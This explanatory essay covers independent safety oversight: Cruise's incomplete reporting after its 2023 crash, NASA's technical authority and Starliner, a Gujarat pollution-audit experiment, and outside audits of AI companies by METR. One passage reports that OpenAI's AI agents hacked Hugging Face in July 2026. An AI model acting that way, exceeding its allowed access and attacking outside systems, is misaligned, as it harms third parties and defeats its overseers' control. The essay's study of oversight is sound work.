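On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The taxi braked but hit her before coming to a stop. Cruise called this second collision unavoidable. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car drove forward and dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived.

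Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024).

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in a company chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. By 7 a.m., employees had discussed the dragging at two meetings, one of them for senior leaders. The investigation never settled what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen the night before, according to Fortune (2024).

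The first news stories had left out the other driver and blamed Cruise for the crash, so executives had some reason to be determined to correct them. But after the morning meetings, Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and showing them a video that ended at the impact. One employee wrote that the leaders were inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner".

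Cruise's dealings with officials varied:

| Officials | What Cruise showed or told them | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator | A video that cut out on 3 October; nothing about the dragging, then or in its first two written reports | 3 October, after the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | A video on 3 October, though the two sides dispute which one; nothing about the dragging | Copy received 13 October |
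| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A phone call on 3 October that left out the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, and the official denies it | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video on 3 October; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | 3 October |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and an engineer had an explanation ready. But the officials had not seen that movement, so they could not ask about it, and nobody at Cruise brought it up. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another agency.

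Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to city officials, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. That explanation is plausible for the meetings, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

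The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because no internet fault affected them. The rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. A company lawyer who had attended the NHTSA meeting and knew the car had moved again suggested changes but did not add the dragging. The second report repeated this account a week later.

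The technology writer Luu argues that the conduct the law firm condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, that would be a reason to worry about such companies starting to build hazardous machines, and it would do little to excuse Cruise.

### A question the safety staff could not decide

Early in the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or outside their immediate surroundings. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

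After one of its driverless taxis injured a pedestrian on 2 October, Cruise kept its fleet running for three more weeks with a fault that it knew about. Its argument was that its cars had driven more than five million miles and this was the first pedestrian injury. After the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. It told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the taxi still on 2 October.

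Cruise's safety staff could ask for a halt but not order one. Uber had nobody whose main job was to ask for one, and a safety department might well have helped, since somebody in it could have objected to removing the second operator. Cruise's engineers found the central fact within about six hours and told their managers. The failure came afterwards, among executives, lawyers, and government affairs and communications staff. More safety engineers would not have fixed that, but an engineer with a direct duty to report to the regulator might have. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had no such duty either when they noticed weaknesses in MCAS.

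SFist (2024) reported that Vogt resigned in November 2023 and that heavy layoffs followed. According to IoT World Today, Cruise confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, and conceded that it had failed to meet regulators' justifiable expectations. In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more favorable conclusion, though companies sometimes accept such terms to end a case.

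These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the driverless service in its home city and halted its plans to expand there. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Safety cases and crash rates

Other companies have published evidence that their vehicles are safe, but publication alone does not prove much. NHTSA had invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of them, as the NTSB pointed out. Uber published its report eight months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise published a safety report less than a year before the San Francisco crash.

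A safety case is more demanding, because the company has to connect its evidence to a specific claim. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. It said it had completed the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, before starting driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system did not need one. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because Aurora had published the outline of its argument but not all the evidence behind it.

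Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes crash data and has published its approach to safety cases. It also hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared its driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the crash reports they used are public. This is the best evidence that a company under loose rules can still put a very safe car on the road.

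If a fleet drives *N* miles without a certain kind of accident, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* per mile, with 95 per cent confidence. Cruise had driven five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before October 2023, so its true rate could have been as high as one such injury every 1.7 million miles. Waymo's record of 56.7 million miles is much longer, but it is still short for measuring deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 or 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so even at the average human rate we would expect fewer than one death over Waymo's distance.

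Crash rates are also poor evidence about a company's culture. They count the San Francisco crash as a single collision that another driver started, and they leave out what Cruise told its regulators. Culture also affects the figures, which rely on companies to report their crashes honestly. Cruise omitted the dragging from reports it filed under the federal order that also supplies the data for Waymo's comparison.

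Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in injury figures because nobody gets hurt. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The company recalled the software in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

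Waymo's managers, much like Vogt and West, had to decide whether a good overall record justified carrying on despite a known fault. They had a better case for doing so, because their record was far longer and nobody had been hurt. But an average over tens of millions of miles is weak evidence about a fault that appears only beside a stopped school bus.

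## What makes a safety function independent in practice?

An organisation chart shows only part of how independent a safety function is. An outsider also has to ask which specific powers the function has, because a company can grant some and withhold others.

| Part of independence | What to check | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who hires, directs and can dismiss the head of the safety function | Uber's head of operations doubled as its safety manager |
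| Budget | Whether a project can cut the money for reviewing it | Before 2003, NASA's programmes paid for their own safety oversight |
| Pay and promotion | Who writes the reviewers' appraisals | Boeing managers kept some influence over unit members' pay |
| Access to information | Whether reviewers can get data without the project's consent | NASA engineers could not get pictures of Columbia's wing |
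| Stop authority | Which steps need the reviewers' signature | Cruise's safety staff could not halt the fleet |
| Overruling | Who can overrule the reviewers, and whether that person must record the reasons | Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice in a private discussion |

### Safety managers with two bosses

Large companies often give a safety manager two bosses, the head of the local site and the head of safety at headquarters. The organization chart shows a solid line to one and a dotted line to the other. According to Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, the dotted-line boss usually has little influence. The solid-line boss normally chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and judges the results. That boss also controls the manager's pay rises and can give or withhold the approval that most people want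 from their boss.

Monteiro and colleagues studied an unnamed oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017. Its safety managers reported primarily to the head of their production unit and secondarily to headquarters. The company had reorganised its human resources staff to report primarily to headquarters, so it was evidently able to centralise a function when it chose to.

The dotted reporting line affected safety decisions. Two production facilities each lost the spare pump from a safety system. Staff at one decided that the risk had risen and paid for a temporary backup. Staff at the other filled in a form, concluded that nothing had changed, and carried on for almost two months until the regulator shut the facility down. When a safety expert gave unwelcome advice, staff sometimes asked an expert in another department instead.

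Senior engineers at headquarters wrote the technical standards, but a production manager could approve exceptions to them. When the engineers began requiring equipment to separate and burn off gas, one unit did not have enough of it. The unit was working on a well with so much gas that even the old standard had required the equipment, but its own staff assessed the risk of working without burning off the gas. Monteiro and colleagues link this arrangement to an accident that severely injured two operators.

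The study covered a single company whose safety function was highly decentralised, so it could not show that centralised companies do better. The exceptions are still informative, because a standard offers little protection if the people who find it inconvenient can waive it.

### Levels of independence in engineering standards

Engineers have tried to define degrees of independence in their standards. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has four, from I0 to I3. Suppose an engineer has written the safety analysis for an electronic brake controller.

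| Level | Is a review compulsory? | Who may review the brake controller |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, only recommended | Anyone who did not write the analysis, such as a colleague at the next desk |
| I1 | Yes | The same colleague |
| I2 | Yes | Someone from another team, with a different direct boss |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the whole department in management, resources and authority over release |

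The level of independence depends on the kind of review and on how dangerous a failure would be, which the standard grades from A to D. For the overall safety assessment, the standard recommends a review at I0 for grade B, and requires I2 for grade C and I3 for grade D. Losing the brakes at speed would normally be grade D, so a colleague on the same team could not do that assessment.

IEC 61508, a broader standard that also covers factories and chemical plants, has a similar scale. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, reproduces part of it. If the brake controller belonged to a factory crane, the lowest of the four safety grades would require only that the assessor be a different person. The second grade would require an independent person or department, the third an independent department or organisation, and the highest an independent organisation.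 Where the standard leaves a choice, a novel or complicated design calls for the more independent assessor.

An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company as the developers. Omron, which makes industrial controls, points to a note in the standard that lets a company use its own people if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. So even at the top of both scales, the reviewer and the designer may ultimately work for the same chief executive.

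These levels determine who may do a review, but not what happens if the reviewer objects and the chief executive wants to launch anyway. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association, treats compliance with ISO 26262 as necessary but not generally sufficient for a safe product.

### An illustration: when does a reviewer object?

A simple calculation suggests why separate management matters. The numbers here are invented. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's judgment, that a product has a serious fault. Let *B* be what the reviewer personally gains from stopping such a fault, and *c* the career cost of objecting. A reviewer who thinks only of personal interest objects if

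*pB* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*B*.

Suppose the reviewer values catching a real fault at 100 points (*B*), but loses 30 points by objecting because the project manager writes the reviewer's appraisal. The reviewer then stays quiet about any fault that seems less than 30 per cent likely. If the company moves pay decisions outside the project, the loss might fall to 5 points and the threshold to 5 per cent. Some loss would remain because the reviewer still socialises with the project team.

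Suppose that in one year the reviewer has ten separate doubts, with probabilities of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 60 per cent. On average, 1.9 of them will be serious faults.

| Who decides the reviewer's pay | Threshold | Objections | Serious faults stopped, on average | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project manager | 30% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Someone outside the project | 5% | 8 | 1.84 | 0.06 |

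With this improvement, about six of the eight objections will be false alarms, compared with one of the two before. It may still save the company money. If a delay costs $1 million and an accident $500 million, it is worth stopping for any fault more than 0.2 per cent likely, and even the protected reviewer objects too rarely.

The calculation assumes that an objection always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*qB*). If managers overrule nine objections in ten, the protected reviewer's threshold rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, which is higher than it was before the pay reform. A reviewer with protected pay but no authority may therefore be less useful than one whose pay is at risk but whose objections are followed.

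Real reviewers also care about the passengers, and many object even when it means great personal sacrifice. But a company that relies on this is asking its reviewers to make that sacrifice for its safety.

### What NASA built after Columbia

NASA has tried the structural remedy for two decades. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia wanted to take technical decisions away from managers responsible for schedule and cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report.

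According to Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also verify launch readiness for itself, decide what counted as an anomaly, and receive its funding directly from NASA headquarters. The power to define anomalies might have made a difference before the accident, because managers had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance job.

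NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers. Its chief engineer issued them warrants, some covering a system such as the orbiter and others a technical discipline. The warrant holders did not report to programme managers, and NASA paid for their work from a common pool at headquarters. They had the same standing as a programme manager on questions of human safety. According to SpaceRef, the task group that checked NASA's preparations to resume flights judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

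A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon changed the arrangement, and from 2006 NASA moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at its centres. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that each project has a chief engineer whom the centre's engineering managers appraise and whose funding is separate from the project's. Other engineers on the project cannot hold the authority, because the project pays them. The chief engineer also sits on the boards that approve design changes, and so hears about problems early.

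The chief engineer's power depends on where a rule comes from. Suppose NASA requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project chooses 1.8 to be safe. The project can go back to 1.5 without the technical authority's approval, but it needs approval to go below 1.5. A refusal is binding unless someone higher up reverses it.

In other disputes the chief engineer can register a formal dissent, which may go as far as NASA's administrator. Meanwhile the project manager may generally proceed "at risk" after informing the next level of management. So the technical authority can veto waivers of NASA's own rules, but in other disputes it can only object on the record. That authority is narrower than the Columbia board proposed. NASA reviewed the system in 2018 and kept both the structure and the separate funding, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

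### The Starliner test flight

On 5 June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule, a trip planned to last about eight days. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed, and it could not move forward until four of them were working again. Starliner docked, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

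The investigators' report, which NASA released in February 2026, was sharply critical. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the capsule's first flight in 2019 had suggested that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem.

The investigators also drew on 66 interviews about how people made decisions. Some interviewees thought NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing were lobbying for the Starliner capsule more than analysing it, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's last flight. Roberto (2026)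 quotes the report as saying that leaders at both organisations communicated "a posture of risk acceptance".

NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Boeing said it had since made substantial technical progress and significant cultural changes.

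NASA's technical authority did not prevent any of this, but the case is less damning than it looks. NASA made the cautious choice to bring the capsule home empty. Another thruster failed during the return, and losing one more would have killed anyone on board. The investigators also approved of the decision to dock.

The investigators' most useful finding, as reported by Aerospace America, was that NASA's hands-off approach to Starliner left it without the understanding it needed to certify the capsule confidently. NASA had bought Starliner as a service and deliberately stayed out of much of its development. Separate funding and a separate boss make it easier for engineers to say that a thruster worries them, but don't give them the knowledge to predict how hot it will get.

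### Does distance cost too much?

After the Columbia space shuttle accident, staff in the US Congress asked David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, how to design a good safety organisation. Woods answered in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that a safety function has to be *independent* enough to challenge senior managers and *involved* in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers. It must also be *informed* about how people actually work and *informative*, using what it knows to direct improvements.

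Woods stressed that these requirements conflict. Managers do not welcome people who question their assumptions, and may keep them busy counting irrelevant things. Reporting directly to top management can make this worse if it takes safety staff away from the work. Safety staff who join in every decision learn much more, but they may come to share the project team's view of the risks.

Woods called the resulting problem "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on a project by raising doubts that halt it. When its managers ask how to fix the problem and still deliver, the safety staff have nothing to offer. After this happens a few times, managers stop inviting them. The protected reviewer in the illustration, with six false alarms a year, could easily end up in this position.

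Woods therefore wanted safety organisations to control substantial money of their own to spend on helping projects. If safety staff noticed that teams handled anomalies badly, for example, they could pay for training. Woods also wanted these organisations to have leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command and funding independent even of headquarters, which goes further than the Columbia board did. The design is persuasive, but Woods gave no example of an organisation that had met all four requirements and kept meeting them.

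The sociologist Andrew Hopkins writes in *Organising for Safety* that "the culture of an organisation is determined to a large extent by its organisational ..." (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). Hopkins argues in the book that campaigns to win over employees seldom work because they don't change the structure. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that this is also why companies like such campaigns. Hopkins would appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose standards.

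Distance is less of a problem for this view than it seems, because a safety specialist can work at a site without answering to its manager. BP adopted this arrangement after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. It placed specialists in its operating units with defined rights to intervene, but had them report through a separate safety function to the top of the company. Monteiro and colleagues, who include Hopkins, recommend something similar. This arrangement provides much of the involvement Woods demands, though a specialist who works with the site's staff every day will still feel some pressure to get along with them.

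Starliner is a difficult case for Hopkins's theory, because NASA had a separate technical authority and its people still found it hard to dissent. Hopkins could reply that the commercial crew programme was also part of NASA's structure, and that its managers' success depended on a launch. That is fair, but if every incentive counts as structure, it is hard to think of a failure the theory could not explain. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that changing who controls pay and waivers will probably alter behaviour more than safety posters will, though it may still not be enough.

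### Setting up internal audit at an AI company

An internal audit unit avoids part of the conflict between involvement and independence, because it stays out of release decisions.

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies developing the most capable AI models should have an internal audit team. Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practices. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) notes that big technology companies usually have an audit team already and need to extend its work to AI, while medium-sized research labs usually have to create one.

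Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked through the design of an audit unit in more detail. The unit needs a *charter*, a document that sets out its purpose and powers. The unit's head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months. A sensible charter would name the records that auditors may see, including test results, incident reports and system logs, so that they do not have to negotiate access to each one.

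The auditors could work at any of three levels:

- **The model.** They check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do. This gets closest to the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly.
- **The systems around it.** They check access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents. Experienced IT auditors already know how to do much of this.
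- **The decisions.** They check who can approve a release or overrule an objection, and whether the company follows its own safety framework. This is the cheapest work and its findings last longest.

Auditing only decisions is risky, because thorough paperwork can hide bad practice. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not fixed a vulnerability it knew about.

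Staffing is difficult because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. The obvious recruits are the company's own safety researchers, but they might audit controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a *cooling-off period*, during which recruits do not audit their former work. In its professional standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors presumes a conflict if less than 12 months have passed since that work. At a company whose teams and tools change every few months, a year-long wait may keep recruits from auditing most of what they know best.

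A company could hire an outside firm to do all its auditing. This is quick to arrange and looks independent, but the firm would need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets and may also hope to sell the company consulting. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour *co-sourcing*, in which an in-house chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material can stay with the in-house auditors, or with the chief alone. This protects secrets, but outsiders who see only the chief's summary have to trust the chief about the rest.

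The usual yearly audit cycle is also slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so more than three could appear between audits. They suggest keeping annual audits for decision-making and stable systems. For sudden problems, such as a release without the required safety approval, they propose shorter reviews of six to eight weeks.

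European rules may encourage companies to set up these units. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for checking how well they manage severe risks, and to reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the checking.

An audit could trace what happened to every objection that safety staff raised in the past year. The auditors would ask who overruled it, what reasons that person recorded, and whether the objector's pay or promotion suffered. They would then report the answers to the board, although at a company whose founder controls the board, the founder may be the person who overruled the objections.

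## Can outside assessors be trusted when the company chooses, pays or admits them?

A *third-party assessor* is an outside body that examines a company's systems or safety practices. Unlike an internal auditor, it has no boss inside the company. But the company usually chooses the assessor and often pays it. An assessor that hopes for more work, or for access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient.

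Researchers have tested experimentally how much this matters, and whether different rules help, though in Indian factories and not in AI companies.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

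The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so presumably many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

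Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central pool, whatever the readings were.
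- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. About 56 per cent of their readings met the legal limits, compared with roughly 85 per cent of the readings the auditors had reported. For soot and other airborne particles, the auditors had put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

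The new rules reduced this gap between reported and real compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the new rules with its audits under the old ones. So the new rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. It had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the study.

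Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effects. They argued that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeating them achieves little if lenient auditors keep winning the most clients. The experiment is therefore weak support for a reform that adopts only one of the changes, such as a central fund.

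### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to other sectors. The problem they found probably does exist elsewhere, since an auditor who depends on the company has a reason to be lenient in any industry, but their remedy is harder to transfer.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Few organisations can assess the most capable AI models, so choosing assessors at random would make less difference. Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against a numerical limit, and an engineer with the same instruments could check the result. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Two competent assessors might honestly disagree, so a difference between their reports would not show which had been lenient.

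Some questions about an AI company, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised before a release, resemble a pollution reading because a second assessor could check the records. Random rechecks could work well for these questions, but they would be much less useful for judging whether the tests were good enough.

### What the proposals would require

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reviews in which an outsider checks whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. A *safety framework* is a company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Compliance is easier to assess than the adequacy of the rules, which these reviews don't cover, so a company with a weak framework could pass. By May 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Two of them, G42 and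 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

Homewood and colleagues described three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four biggest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
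| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company broke its rules | It delays nothing | It delays certain steps until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain steps until it complies in key areas |

A minimal outside review would be almost useless to outsiders. An accountant who saw only the organisation chart could confirm that a company has a safety committee, but not that anyone takes its advice, and the company could still announce that it had passed an outside review.

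In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed broader audits that would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see training processes, records of decisions and the insides of models, and would interview staff. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they are also among the few people who have done such assessments.

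Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even the best assessors today have to take much of what a company tells them on trust.

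The company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a new model can make an audit out of date within days.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, and want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a new nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

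The oversight body is the most promising of these ideas, provided it repeats some of the auditors' work. Gujarat already certified auditors, limited how long they could keep a client and threatened to strike them off, but they still filed false reports. Their behaviour changed because of a package of reforms that also stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### Six days at OpenAI

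An assessor can decline payment from a company and still need its permission to test its models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has assessed models from most of the leading American AI companies. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens to use them.

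In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They published a 91-page analysis in late August, on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, though the investigators wrote that they had focused "mostly" on that week. OpenAI's own report also covered the periods before and after, when managers might have noticed warnings or responded to them. The public had to rely mainly on the company's account of those periods.

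OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers could at least tell where important evidence was missing.

A company that sets the dates and length of an investigation can limit what it finds without asking anyone to soften a conclusion, and nothing here suggests that these investigators were lenient. METR seems to have anticipated such limits. On 28 July it had published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need.

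### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, and its reviews became more critical. In October 2025 METR (2025) judged that the redactions in a pilot report were justified on balance, but acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was too small, with questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk.

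Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much more access that summer. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

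Readers could not check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

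On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

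*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the business writer Markus Brinsa (2026), compares Anthropic's public and private wording about the speed-up from AI. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as large but less than a doubling. Privately, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR could see the difference because it had read both versions. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

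Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below 2, and only someone with the private report could have corrected them. This is the best evidence so far that access is worth having, even on the company's terms. It also shows that an assessor who needs a company's permission can criticise the company in public and keep that access.

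One assessor's record does not show that others would behave the same way. METR has large donations, a reputation that depends on candour, and several other AI companies to work with. A small firm that earned most of its income from one client would be much closer to the Gujarat auditors' position.

### Why companies restrict access

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

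Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A second expert with access to the full evidence could check the redactions without publishing secrets, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked the readings.

Companies also worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and, in a second incident, had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to let assessors read records only on company premises and to log what they open, but it doesn't justify letting the company approve their conclusions.

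Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, Reuters reported in October 2026. Anthropic then announced a three-tier system, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
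| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact; the assessor can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

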